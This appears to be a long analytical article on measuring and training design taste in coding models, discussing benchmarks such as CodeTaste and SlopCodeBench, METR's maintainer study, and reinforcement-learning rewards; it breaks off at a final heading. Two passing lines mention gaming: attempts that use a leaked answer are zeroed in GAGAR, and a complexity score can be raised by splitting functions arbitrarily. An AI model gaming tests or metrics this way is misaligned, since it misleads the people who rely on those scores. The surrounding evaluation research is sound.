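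They divided web pages about mathematics into short passages. For each passage, GPT-4o-mini wrote out the background knowledge and reasoning that the author might have relied on. If X is the passage and Z the inferred thinking, ordinary training teaches a model to predict X. The new method teaches it the probability of both together,

p(Z, X) = p(Z) · p(X | Z),

by placing the thinking before the passage and training on the combined text as usual. At random, the researchers instead placed the thinking after the passage, which taught the same model to infer thoughts from finished text.

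One experiment compared three versions of a small model with 1.1 billion weights on MATH, a set of competition problems. The version trained on the original pages solved 5.7% of the problems, and the version trained on the same pages with inferred thinking added solved 25.4%. A third version, trained on step-by-step paraphrases of the pages, solved 19.4%, so about 70% of the improvement was available without adding inferred thinking to the original text.

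GPT-4o-mini is much stronger than the model being trained, and may simply have passed on some of its ability. Ruan and colleagues therefore also had the small model write its own thoughts, after a little initial help. It produced several candidate thoughts for each passage, favoured those that best accounted for the text, trained on them and repeated this. Its results improved over at least three rounds, and more candidates per passage led to larger gains.

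Invented thinking works well in mathematics because a correct derivation is useful even if the author found the answer another way. In one problem from the paper, two consecutive square numbers differ by 35. Since (n + 1)² − n² = 2n + 1, n must be 17, and the larger square is 324. Anyone can check these steps. But a design decision often has no such derivation, and a fluent writer can defend either option. If the chess club used two machines, a model could write that reliability mattered most, and if the club used one, the model could write that saving money mattered most. A model trained on both explanations would learn to justify decisions but might not learn to make them.

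Developers of code models are nevertheless applying the idea on a large scale. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of open models whose training data includes material made from about 21 million pull requests. A large language model, Qwen3.5, read each pull request's discussion, the original files and the changes. It then wrote a task description, the developer's supposed reasoning before each commit or file, and a closing summary. Only these passages are synthetic, not the code.

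Qwen3.5 can use a reason given in the discussion, but otherwise it has to invent one after seeing what the developer did. The procedure also skips any pull request that needs a prompt of more than 32,000 tokens, which probably removes some of the longest design discussions. To measure what the reasons contribute, researchers could train one model on this data and another on a copy with half of the reasons replaced with false ones. If both models chose designs equally well, the benefit of the training would have to come from something else, such as the task descriptions or the order of the steps.

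*Understanding by Reconstruction* (2026) expands whole repositories into sequences of planning, reasoning and coding. It replaces an invented thought with a revised version only if the revision lowers the perplexity of the real code, meaning that a model assigns the code a higher probability. In symbols, the goal is a thought z that maximizes log p(x | z), where x is the code.

This test should remove thoughts unrelated to the code, but it can't identify good reasons. Suppose a model gives the club's load balancer a probability of 0.3. Telling the model that the club expects a rush of visitors might raise this to 0.8, but so might telling it that the volunteer runs load balancers at work. The thought "I will now add a load balancer" would raise it almost to 1 without giving a reason.

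An agent can also learn from old commits without guessing why developers made them. In *Learning to Commit* (2026), an agent works through a project's earlier commits, compares its own attempts with the developers' changes, and records the lessons in a document to consult on later tasks. If it kept adding load balancers where the chess club's volunteers had always used one machine, it could note that they prefer one machine. That would help with most of the club's future changes. But without knowing the reason, the agent might recommend one machine even if hosting a world championship would bring more traffic than one machine could handle.

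## How models' design choices compare with those of developers

A model might make good design choices without being able to explain them, so researchers also compare its choices with those developers made in the same code. Refactorings suit this comparison because both versions work and somebody preferred the later one. *CodeTaste* (Thillen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) turns 100 large refactorings into a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for comparing models.

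### How CodeTaste works

Thillen and colleagues searched popular GitHub projects for commits that edited at least 45 files and whose messages contained words such as "deduplicate". They removed commits that changed only documentation, had a small language model rate the rest, and kept 100 that they could test and score automatically. These come from 87 repositories in six programming languages. The developers edited an average of 2,605 lines in 92 files per commit.

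The researchers prepared each task in three steps:

1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 read the commit and the discussion around it and wrote a detailed description of the refactoring, averaging 1,921 characters. A second pass reduced this to a phrase of about 38 characters that names only the area to improve. The researchers checked by hand that no phrase revealed the answer.
2. An agent set up the project as it was before the refactoring, with its tests. The researchers removed the later history and cut off the internet so that nobody could look up the answer.
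3. Another agent wrote rules, which are code patterns that a program can search for. Some describe code that should disappear, and others describe code that should appear. The agent couldn't see the developers' new version, but a program accepted a rule only if it told the old version and the new one apart.

In one task, the developers of gqlgen, a tool for the Go language, replaced the type name `interface{}` with its newer equivalent, `any`. The rules for this task check whether any uses of the old name remain and whether the new name appears where it belongs.

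The score for a refactoring, called alignment, is

A = PASS × IFR,

where IFR, the instruction-following rate, is the share of rules that the new code satisfies. PASS is 1 if the tests do no worse than they did in repeated runs on the developers' own two versions, and 0 otherwise. An agent that satisfies 60 of 80 rules scores 0.75 if the program still works and nothing if it doesn't. An agent that changes nothing also scores zero, because the old code satisfies none of the rules.

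The agents attempted every task under four conditions. In one, they received the full description. In the other three, they received only the short phrase and either started editing at once, wrote a plan first, or wrote five plans, from which a judge that had read the full description picked the one closest to the developers' refactoring.

| Model | Full description | Phrase only | Phrase, then a plan | Phrase, judge picks from five plans |
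|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 69.6% | 7.9% | 15.1% | 20.6% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Mini | 34.4% | 7.2% | 9.8% | 4.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32.1% | 6.2% | 10.7% | 10.1% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 30.5% | 7.0% | 3.4% | 7.4% |
| Qwen3 Coder | 10.7% | 2.0% | 2.1% | 2.2% |

When given the full description, the models differed largely in how often they broke the program. Claude Sonnet 4.5 satisfied 67% of the rules but kept the tests passing in only 43% of the tasks. It often broke them by running search-and-replace commands across the whole project. GPT-5.2 made more targeted edits and kept the tests passing in 76% of the tasks.

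### Thinking of options and choosing among them

GPT-5.2 could therefore carry out most of these refactorings when told what to do, but it seldom came up with them by itself. When it was given only the phrase, its changes still passed the tests in 87% of tasks, partly because they were much smaller. It edited an average of 632 lines, compared with 1,978 when it had the full description.

The Java testing tool Mockito was one of the worst cases. Its developers had split one crowded package of internal code into five and renamed several central classes. The agents received the phrase "Improve internal organization and naming". GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected spelling mistakes in class names and tidied some other names, but they didn't change the structure, and GPT-5.2 satisfied none of the rules.

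Writing a plan first nearly doubled GPT-5.2's score. The plan gave the model no new information, so it must already have had some of the knowledge it needed. Without a plan, it tended to start on the first flaw it noticed. But planning doesn't reliably help, since MiniMax M2.7's score fell by half.

The judge's choice is more informative because it helps to separate the ability to think of a good design from the ability to recognise it as better than the others. If GPT-5.2 had always thought of the developers' refactoring but usually picked something else, a judge who knew the answer would have raised its score to near 69.6%. The score reached only 20.6%, about five points more than with a single plan, so in most tasks none of the five plans can have been close to what the developers did. Thillen and colleagues nevertheless present this result under the heading "Suggestions Generally Include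 Human Choices", which is too generous to the models.

The estimate is rough, though. In a check on pairs of plans with known scores, the judge picked the better plan 71% of the time, so a perfect judge would have found somewhat more. The full description also contains details that a plan with the same basic idea would lack. With only 100 tasks, the 95% confidence intervals for the last two conditions, roughly 9% to 21% and 14% to 27%, overlap considerably.

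Nobody asked GPT-5.2 to choose among its own five plans, so its choices can't be compared with the judge's. If it chose as well as the judge did, its taste, meaning its ability to choose well among the options it has, would be fine, and its weakness would be in coming up with options. The same distinction applies to the developers, who can't have chosen designs they never considered.

### When a different refactoring counts as a failure

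An agent can also score badly on CodeTaste by doing something reasonable. For Bytebase, a database management tool, the agent was given the phrase "Refactor routing system". Bytebase has routing code in both the server and the web interface. The developers had standardised names in the web interface, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 reorganised the server's routing code and satisfied none of the rules. A new employee given the same phrase might have done the same, or asked which part was meant.

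In the AWS CLI, Amazon's command-line program, the developers had stopped using an outside package in their tests because Python now includes the same feature. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made that replacement in 144 of 178 test files. But it imported the feature directly from Python, while the developers had imported it through a file of their own, and it satisfied only 15.6% of the rules. Thillen and colleagues call the penalty for the direct import "a bit harsh". GPT-5.2 deserved its 3.1% on the same task, because it left all 178 test files unchanged and added a small file that kept the old import lines working.

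The agents did very well where the phrase left little room for choice. When told to modernise type declarations in gqlgen, GPT-5.2 satisfied every rule and Claude Sonnet 4.5 93.3% of them. Any experienced Go programmer would probably have thought of the same change. The average of 7.9% therefore combines tasks with one conventional answer, tasks with several good answers, and tasks where the agent had to guess which part of the program somebody had in mind.

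That average is hard to interpret without a human score to compare it with, and there isn't one. The developers' own change gets 100% by construction. Another maintainer of Mockito, given the same five words, might have split the package into four parts, or seven, and scored 30%. GPT-5.2's 20.6% would look respectable if people typically scored 30%, but poor if they scored 80%. Thillen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't predict a realistic upper bound. Someone could measure it by giving the phrases to people who know each project but haven't seen the refactoring.

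Some of the rules may be too strict. The researchers used a second model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to remove any that enforced an arbitrary choice, such as the exact name of a new class. A human expert checked 30 rules about code that should appear and agreed with Gemini on 24. Gemini had kept 19 of the 30, and the expert considered five of those too restrictive. If that sample is typical, about a quarter of the rules of this kind that Gemini kept penalise harmless differences. However, nearly four in five of all the rules concern old code that should disappear.

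Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the descriptions and rules, acted as the judge and was one of the agents tested. This doesn't seem to have helped it much, since GPT-5.2 beat it in every column of the table. A more basic problem is that CodeTaste treats the developers' choice as correct, although nobody checked whether the project was easier to maintain afterwards.

### Maintainers' verdicts on AI pull requests

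Maintainers can instead judge a model's work on its merits, whether or not it matches an earlier change. In March 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a study in which maintainers did this. The study started from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from Python projects. The benchmark's automated grader runs the project's tests on each proposed fix.

METR hired four active maintainers of three of those projects, scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests, 265 that had passed the grader and 31 that had failed. The study covered 95 issues and five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) to Claude Sonnet 4.5 (late 2025). The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each pull request. They accepted it or asked for changes, and gave their main reason.

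To find out how strict the maintainers were, METR also mixed in 47 of the original fixes written by people, all of which the projects had merged years earlier. The maintainers accepted only about 68% of them.

METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, the rate at which maintainers accepted human fixes that had already been merged. Suppose a model passes the grader on 58 of 100 issues, and the maintainers would merge 23 of its fixes. The raw gap is 35 percentage points. Dividing 23% by 0.68 gives about 34%, which reduces the gap to 24 points. These figures are invented, but they are close to METR's averages, which were gaps of 34.9 points before the adjustment and 24.2 after it.

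The 68% comes from only 47 fixes, and METR's margins of error don't include the uncertainty from that small sample. If those fixes are treated as a simple random sample, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be between about 54% and 80%. Over that range, the average gap would be between about 15 and 29 points. The maintainers were clearly harder to satisfy than the tests, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

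Taste accounts for only part of the gap. Some fixes that passed the tests didn't solve the problem or broke other code. The maintainers rejected others for their quality alone, for instance because they were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. The reasons for failure changed as models improved. Compared with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 had fewer fixes that failed the grader and more whose only fault was poor quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on quality, while GPT-5's code quality was markedly worse than that of Anthropic's models.

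METR warned against reading the result as a fundamental limit on what agents can do. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor normally revises a pull request after the first review. METR also thought better prompts could fix many of the quality problems. It found what it called weak evidence that maintainers' acceptance was rising 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores.

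The grader also makes mistakes. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* audits SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark built in a similar way, and estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken. Some tests require details that the task never mentioned, so they fail working solutions. Others check too little and pass incomplete ones. OpenAI had already concluded that SWE-bench Verified no longer meaningfully measured software skill. In METR's study, though, the grader rarely rejected good fixes. The maintainers reviewed 31 fixes that the grader had failed, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue where it had wrongly rejected a fix.

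### How far maintainers disagree

The maintainers' 68% acceptance rate for human fixes also bears on how well anyone can measure taste. Maintainers had originally approved all 47 fixes, but other maintainers, or perhaps the same ones years later, would have sent back about 15.

Some of these rejections had nothing to do with taste. The maintainers couldn't use the usual automatic checks, and a project's standards can change over several years. Their objections were also often minor. They rated about 85% of the human fixes as at least 80% of the way to being ready, so they must have considered around half of the ones they rejected nearly acceptable. Minor objections don't fully explain the models' shortfall, though. When METR counted every fix rated above 80% as a success, the models still scored roughly half of what the grader gave them.

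Two situations could produce a 68% acceptance rate. In one, maintainers would all agree about each fix, and about a third of the old fixes fall short of current standards. A model could then learn to predict the verdicts perfectly. In the other, 68 of every 100 maintainers would accept any given fix, so the outcome depends on who reviews it. Even a model that knew this split could predict a randomly chosen maintainer's verdict no more than 68% of the time. The truth is presumably somewhere in between.

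METR's data can't be used to estimate the ceiling, because only one maintainer reviewed each fix. Scikit-learn had two maintainers in the study, but METR divided the fixes between them at random. If both had reviewed the same fixes, their rate of agreement would have given a first estimate.

That ceiling limits only how well a model can predict verdicts. A model could still get more than 68% of its own fixes accepted by avoiding whatever any sizeable group of maintainers dislikes. Disagreement is a bigger problem for a benchmark like CodeTaste, which treats one group's choice as the answer. If three equally good developers would reorganise Mockito in three different ways, a model with excellent taste will usually appear wrong.

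### Extending one's own code

Both studies judge a single change, but *Beyond the Prior*'s rule of thumb is that the better of two working designs is the one that causes less pain six months later. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests these later effects more directly by making agents build on their own code. It has 36 programming problems, each divided into three to eight stages, for a total of 196 stages. At every stage, the agent receives a new requirement and the code it has written so far, but it has no memory of why it wrote the code that way.

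One problem asks for a program that searches source code. At first it only has to find text in Python files. The second stage adds JavaScript and C++, the third adds searches by code structure, the fourth adds automatic corrections, and the fifth adds Go, Rust and Java. An agent that scatters Python-specific code throughout the first version will have to rewrite much of it twice, which it could avoid by putting everything about a language behind one common interface. The agent gets no hints about which structure to choose, because the instructions describe only what the program should do and the tests stay hidden.

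Besides running the tests, Orlanski and colleagues calculate two measures of quality. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicates or match a list of wasteful patterns. Structural erosion shows how much of a program's complexity has piled up in functions that are already complicated. Each function has a mass,

mass = CC × √(lines of code),

where CC is its cyclomatic complexity, roughly the number of decisions it contains plus one. Erosion is the share of the total mass in functions with a CC above 10.

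Suppose a program has one function with a CC of 16 and 100 lines, and ten small ones with a CC of 4 and 16 lines each. The large function has a mass of 160, and the small ones have a combined mass of 160, so erosion is 50%. If the agent adds the next feature to the large function, bringing it to a CC of 21 and 144 lines, erosion rises to 61%. If it instead puts the feature in a new function with a CC of 5 and 25 lines, erosion falls to 46%.

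None of the 15 models completed all the stages of any problem. The best, GPT-5.5, passed every test at 14.8% of the stages. This standard is demanding because the tests for earlier stages still apply, and one early mistake can cause failures at every later stage. GPT-5.5 passed the core tests, which cover only what the instructions state or show, at 66.8% of the stages.

Erosion rose in 77% of the runs and verbosity in 75.5%. In one run, the main function written by Claude Opus 4.7 grew from 38 lines to 240. The agent wrote nearly identical blocks of code for seven command-line options instead of writing one helper function for all of them.

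For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues measured 473 public Python repositories.

| | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|
| Agents, average over all stages | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| Public repositories, latest version | 0.34 | 0.19 |

Hobby projects with fewer than 100 stars did about as well as famous ones. Erosion also rose over time in 53% of the repositories, compared with 77% of the agents' runs. It rose five times as fast per step for agents, but their steps were much larger, since each one adds a whole feature while a commit may change a few lines. The agents were also writing small new programs, and their instructions didn't mention quality.

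When the instructions did mention quality, the agents' code looked much better. When told to avoid a list of habits that make code wordy and overcomplicated, GPT-5.5 cut its verbosity from 0.32 to 0.21 and its erosion from 0.49 to 0.21, well below the average for human repositories. But the share of stages at which it passed every test fell from 14.8% to 9.2%. That share also fell for GPT-5.4 and stayed level for GPT-5.3 Codex.

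This result counts against using the two measures as a proxy for taste. If the tidier code had been better designed for the next requirement, the agents should have extended it more successfully. Perhaps they put effort into tidiness that should have gone into correctness, or perhaps having short functions matters less than having the right ones. An agent can improve its score on a complexity measure by splitting a long function at arbitrary points, which may make the code harder to follow.

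### Results for newer models

The models in these three studies date from 2024 to early 2026. Much stronger models have appeared since, but they do only slightly better on SlopCodeBench. In November 2026, GPT-6 Astra led the benchmark's public leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*. It passed every test at 32 of the 196 stages (16.3%), three more stages than GPT-5.5.

| Model (effort setting) | Passed every test | Passed core tests | Erosion |
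|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (high) | 14.8% | 66.8% | 0.49 |
| GPT-6 Astra (extra high) | 16.3% | 69.4% | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (medium) | 14.3% | 74.0% | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (extra high) | 12.8% | 71.9% | 0.50 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (extra high) | 13.3% | 72.5% | 0.47 |

Erosion has hardly improved and remains above the human average. Verbosity is harder to track over time because the leaderboard uses a longer list of wasteful patterns than the original study did, and its figures are inconsistent. It lists 83% of GPT-6 Astra's lines as matching a wasteful pattern but puts the model's verbosity at 16%, although verbosity is supposed to include every matching line. The leaderboard didn't yet include Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra.

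Another benchmark, Senior SWE-Bench, scores taste separately from correctness. A "basic" solution passes the tests, while a "tasteful" one must also avoid bloat and follow the project's practices, as judged by two language models. Ehrenberg (2026) reported in *Senior SWE-Bench gets a promotion* that Claude Opus 4.7 produced tasteful solutions for 18.1% of tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 for 30.5% and Claude Opus 5 for 34.7%. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol tied with Opus 5 for first place.

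Newer models therefore write more code that these judges approve of, but correctness has improved faster. Claude Opus 5 passed the tests on 62.1% of the tasks, up from about 44% for Opus 4.8, so the gap between working and tasteful solutions grew from around 14 percentage points to 27. Opus 5 solved most of the additional problems in a way the judges didn't like.

The three leading models each found tasteful solutions to 33 of the 95 tasks, but often to different ones. All three succeeded on only 13 tasks, and at least one succeeded on 55. Running all three and always choosing the best result would therefore raise the success rate from 35% to 58%. Some of that gain would come from correctness, but it suggests that a better way of choosing among available answers could help these models a good deal, unlike GPT-5.2 on CodeTaste.

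These scores are sensitive to how the test is run. Three weeks earlier, in *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench*, Ehrenberg (2026) had given GPT-5.5 a tasteful rate of 15.9%. The rate rose to 29.5% on the revised leaderboard, which used a different set of tasks, more attempts and two judges instead of one. Ehrenberg says the judges' opinions matched those of human experts in testing. However, the leaderboard has no score for human developers, so it can show that models are improving but not how close they are to people.

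LibraryDesignBench, another benchmark on Snorkel AI's site, has agents design software libraries and then tests whether other agents can use them, so its scores don't rely on anyone's opinion. Claude Opus 5.5 led with a pass rate of 48.9%. A library that is easy for agents to use may not be easy for people, but this is one of the few tests that measure how well a design serves its later users.

In November 2026, METR published results for a wider range of tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. Neither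 task involves software design, but designing a test is similar in that many versions would run correctly and few would be worth using.

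## Training coding models on quality that tests do not measure

Newer models have improved faster at passing tests than at writing code that reviewers like, probably partly because of how they are trained. In a common form of reinforcement learning for coding agents, a model makes several attempts at one task, and each attempt scores 1 if it passes the tests and 0 if it fails. An attempt's advantage is its score minus the group's average. Training then makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

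Suppose a model makes four attempts to repair the chess club's entry form, and two pass. The average score is 0.5, so the passing attempts each get a credit of 0.5 and the failing ones get −0.5. One passing attempt may correct the three faulty lines, while the other leaves them and adds a second form to work around them. *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL* (Dong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that equal credit teaches a model to solve the task but doesn't favour the cleaner solution. If all four attempts pass, every credit is zero, and the model learns nothing from the task, however much the solutions differ in quality.

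The score can separate two solutions that both pass the tests only if it includes some other standard. For this standard, researchers have tried the change that developers merged, the reactions of reviewers and users, and written criteria that another model applies.

### Resemblance to the merged change

Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RL*, rewarded a model for writing the same fix as the developers. The model received a bug report and the contents of the relevant files, reasoned about the problem, and proposed edits. Its reward was

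R = −1 if the edits had the wrong format, and otherwise the similarity between its patch and the merged one,

where a patch is a text that lists the lines a change removes and adds. A standard Python function calculates the similarity as twice the number of matching characters divided by the combined length of the two texts. If each patch has 200 characters and 180 of them match, the reward is 0.9. The method never has to run the code, so it works even for projects that nobody can easily install and test. Wei and colleagues could therefore draw on about 11 million merged pull requests, from which they selected bug fixes with a linked issue.

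The resulting model, based on Llama 3, solved 41.0% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, then the best result for a model with fewer than 100 billion weights. To reach that score, it wrote 500 patches for each issue and used tests to choose one. In a simpler comparison, where models were told which files to change and had a single try, training raised the share of issues repaired from 5.4% to 34.8%. Much of that gain came from learning to format edits correctly, which the original model did only 12.2% of the time. A model trained by imitation, on data built from the same pull requests and some other material, formatted its edits just as reliably and repaired 29.6% of the issues.

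These results measure only correctness. The reward could also teach some taste, such as where projects usually put a fix, how large they make it and which existing functions they reuse, because a patch that doesn't follow these habits will share less text with the merged one. But Wei and colleagues kept only merged pull requests, so the model never learns which designs were rejected. Any difference from the merged patch lowers the reward, even if it is an improvement, so if the chess club's volunteer installed two machines where one would do, the model gets the highest reward by proposing two.

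Textual similarity is also a crude measure of similarity in design. A patch that has one wrong comparison sign but otherwise matches the real one scores almost 1, while a correct patch that solves the problem in another file may score very low. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their reward may discourage equivalent solutions. When they rewarded only exact matches, the average reward was still close to zero at the end of training, because real patches vary so much.

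They also describe the model as recovering the developers' reasoning. But the reward depends only on the patch, so any reasoning that leads to the same patch earns the same reward. A model could learn to write plausible reasons without learning the developers' actual ones.

### Reactions from reviewers and users

Reviewers state in their comments what was wrong with a working version, and the merged patch alone doesn't show this. In *Leveraging Reward Models for Guiding Code Review Comment Generation*, Ben Sghaier, Tufano and colleagues (2025) used 176,616 rounds of code review, each with the submitted code, a comment and the revised code. They trained a model to write such comments, but not to write code.

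For the paper's most successful reward, a second model revised the code according to the comment. The closer this revision came to the developer's, the higher the reward. The paper gives the example of a comment that a function is "unnecessarily complex", which is true but doesn't tell the author what to do. A comment that recommends replacing the function's conditions with Python's `or` operator is much easier to act on.

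With this reward, the comments' median BLEU score rose from 7.05 to 8.67. BLEU measures word overlap with the human comments on a scale from 0 to 100. The language model o3-mini rated the new comments better in 70% of 1,000 comparisons with comments from the model before reinforcement learning. Its ratings matched a human judge's on 76 of 100 pairs.

The reward favours comments that lead to the right edit, whether or not they explain it. The dataset also contains only comments that led to a revision. If a reviewer asks whether the chess club needs a load balancer, and the volunteer convinces them that it does, the dataset omits the discussion, even though it contains a good reason, because the code did not change. *Sphinx* (2026) trains a reviewing model with a checklist instead. It builds its example comments by comparing a language model's version of a change with the merged code, so the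 merged code is again the standard.

In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the Qwen team analysed how senior engineers at its company reacted to a coding assistant's work during their conversations with it. A language model labelled each of the engineers' replies as positive, negative or neutral towards the assistant's previous work. It had to quote evidence for each label and choose neutral when in doubt. It also recorded whether any criticism was fair, since an engineer may reject work that follows the instructions exactly.

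The dataset has 535,737 labelled rounds from 125,528 sessions. Excluding the opening requests, 76.6% of the replies were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. Satisfied users usually just moved on to the next request.

The team then trained a model to make the responses users liked more likely and those they disliked less likely. For each response, it calculated

r = log π(response) − log π₀(response),

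where π is the probability under the model in training and π₀ the probability under a frozen copy from before training. Training pushes r up for liked responses and down for disliked ones, and continues ordinary text prediction on the neutral ones. Compared with plain imitation of all the responses, this raised the score on SWE-bench Verified from 54.2% to 59.8%, and on an internal set of programming tasks from 14.8% to 28.1%.

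The team also trained the model to imitate responses while giving the disliked ones less weight. Ignoring the disliked responses lowered the average score on three benchmarks from 41.8% to 37.2%, while reducing their weight by a fifth raised it to 44.4%. The disliked responses evidently contained much worth learning, and declined pull requests may too.

Most of the criticism wasn't about taste, though. Errors in carrying out the task made up 56.6% of the negative reasons and misunderstandings another 21.1%. Complaints about design could account for at most part of the remaining 22.3%.

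Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its Composer model on users' reactions. According to *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, the company releases a version of the model, turns users' responses into rewards and can release an updated version about five hours later. In a comparison between versions, the rate at which the agent's edits stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

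Whether users keep an edit gives a little evidence about its later consequences, which repositories usually lack. But Composer gets most of its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, too early to show whether the code's structure will make changes difficult months later. Users may also keep code because they haven't read it. Outside researchers can't easily study these signals because, as *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) notes, companies rarely expose detailed logs of which suggestions developers accept.

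### Declined pull requests and maintenance costs

Declined pull requests are public, and several recent studies have used them to train models that predict maintainers' decisions. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected 44,751 merged and declined pull requests from 594 repositories. They measured predictions by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen merged pull request above a randomly chosen declined one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

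Spangher and colleagues started with checks that a program could run, such as whether any passing test had started to fail. Adding written criteria, which a language model applied, raised the AUC by only 0.020 to 0.073 (95% interval). The most predictive criteria included whether the message explained what had changed and why, and whether the change had a single purpose. The researchers withheld their result for a model trained directly on the pull requests, partly because its input limit was too short for at least half of the code changes. So it remains unclear how much maintainers' decisions depend on preferences that the criteria missed.

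The labels, which record whether each pull request was merged or declined, need a lot of cleaning before anyone could use them as rewards. In the raw data, 71% of the pull requests came from repositories that merged at least 85% of what they received, so a model could predict well just by recognising the repository. Some titles also gave away the answer with phrases such as "do not merge". The researchers removed these phrases and kept equal numbers of merged and declined pull requests within each repository.

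Other studies found further limits in pull request data. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) inspected 654 rejected pull requests and found no clear reviewer feedback in 67.9% of them. In *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026), the best classifier identified rejected security changes with an F1 score of 0.64, and the researchers blamed weak signals in the data more than the classifiers. *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (2026) found that acceptance was strongly associated with how a pull request was presented. A model rewarded for getting pull requests merged might therefore improve its descriptions more than its designs.

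The difficulty of later maintenance would be closer to what design taste is supposed to reduce. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) measures this by having an agent attempt the same later task twice, once from its own earlier code and once from the developers' code. The difference in results shows how much harder it is to build on the agent's code. In one example, the agent solves the task from the developers' code but fails it from its own, because it reuses faulty logic it wrote earlier.

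The study uses this difference for evaluation, but it could also serve as a reward. A design would be rewarded if later changes to it succeeded, even if it looked nothing like the merged one. Training would then take much more compute, because each reward would require several further tasks. The reward would also have to distinguish poor design from plain bugs, since the faulty logic in the example had already failed its own tests.

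### Ranking the solutions that pass

Dong and colleagues at Xiaomi keep the test-based reward but use a grader to divide the credit among passing attempts. Their method, GAGAR, gives the grader all attempts at a task together, with the repository, the test results and a full record of what the agent did. The grader, a fine-tuned version of Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, reads a summary, opens the parts that need closer inspection, and can run its own checks. Passing attempts that used a leaked answer get zero reward, and the grader then scores the rest from 1 to 5 on five criteria.

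| Criterion | Weight | Good sign | Bad sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable approach | 30% | Fixes the root cause | Works around the symptom |
| Precision | 25% | Changes the right places | Scatters special cases |
| Minimal changes | 20% | Makes only necessary edits | Refactors unrelated code |
| Side effects | 15% | Preserves surrounding behaviour | Adds risks to core code |
| Consistency | 10% | Reuses what the project already has | Invents its own mechanism |

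The scores sort the attempts into three tiers and give a first ranking within each tier. The grader can revise that ranking if it cites evidence, and can leave ties. Each attempt's place determines a quality factor f, from 1 for the best of the strong solutions down to 0.2 for those with major defects. Its new credit is

A* = (1 − p) · f / f̄,

where p is the share of all attempts that passed and f̄ is the average quality factor of the passing ones.

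In the chess club example, two of four attempts pass, so p is 0.5. If the clean solution has a factor of 1 and the clumsy one 0.5, f̄ is 0.75. The clean solution's credit is then 0.5 × 1 / 0.75 ≈ 0.67, and the clumsy one's is 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.75 ≈ 0.33. Their credits still add up to 1, as they did when each got 0.5, and the failed attempts keep their −0.5.

Multiplying each credit by its factor without rescaling would have left 0.5 and 0.25, so the penalties for failure would have outweighed the rewards for success. When Dong and colleagues tried this, scores became unstable and the average attempt grew from 47,100 to 114,100 tokens over 30 training steps, compared with growth from 46,500 to 69,900 under the full method. The actual program also caps the rescaling at 1.5 times. With factors of 1 and 0.2, the cap would apply and the credits would be 0.775 and 0.175, which total slightly less than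 1.

For the main comparison, the researchers trained the 310-billion-weight MiMo-V2.6-Flash on coding tasks with and without GAGAR, from the same starting point. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, the model trained only on test results fell from 58.5% at step 20 to 50.2% at step 28, when the researchers stopped its training. The model trained with GAGAR scored 62.2% at step 28 and peaked at 63.4% at step 44. On SWE-bench Pro, the test-only model levelled off at about 59%, while the GAGAR model reached 62.5% at step 52.

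GAGAR's 12-point lead on DeepSWE at step 28 exaggerates the benefit, because the model trained only on tests was getting worse. GAGAR peaked about five points above that model's score at step 20, but needed more than twice as many steps to get there. Still, ranking for quality didn't reduce correctness here, whereas GPT-5.5 passed fewer tests when instructed to write tidier code.

To measure quality, Dong and colleagues pooled up to three attempts per method on each of 30 DeepSWE tasks. Claude Opus 5 ranked the attempts on the same five criteria, without being told which method had produced each one. At step 28, GAGAR's attempts averaged 4.03 out of 5 for quality, against 3.70 for the test-only model's. GAGAR's passing attempts won an average of 69.8% of their comparisons.

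The win rate among passing attempts is more useful than the average score, because failed attempts could lower the test-only model's average. But the evaluation shows only that GAGAR learned the criteria it was trained on. A different judge applied those criteria, so it is less likely that the model had merely learned the original grader's quirks. No maintainers took part, and nobody measured whether the code was easier to extend.

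GAGAR also can't teach taste on some tasks. If only one attempt passes, there is no better solution to shift credit to. Because f equals f̄, the formula gives that attempt full credit however clumsy it is, although the cap on rescaling reduces the credit if f is below about 0.67. If all 16 attempts pass, the training program discards the whole group, because it keeps only groups with both passes and failures. So once a model passes every attempt at a kind of task, it gets no more training on quality there, even though quality is all it has left to learn.

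### Where the taste comes from

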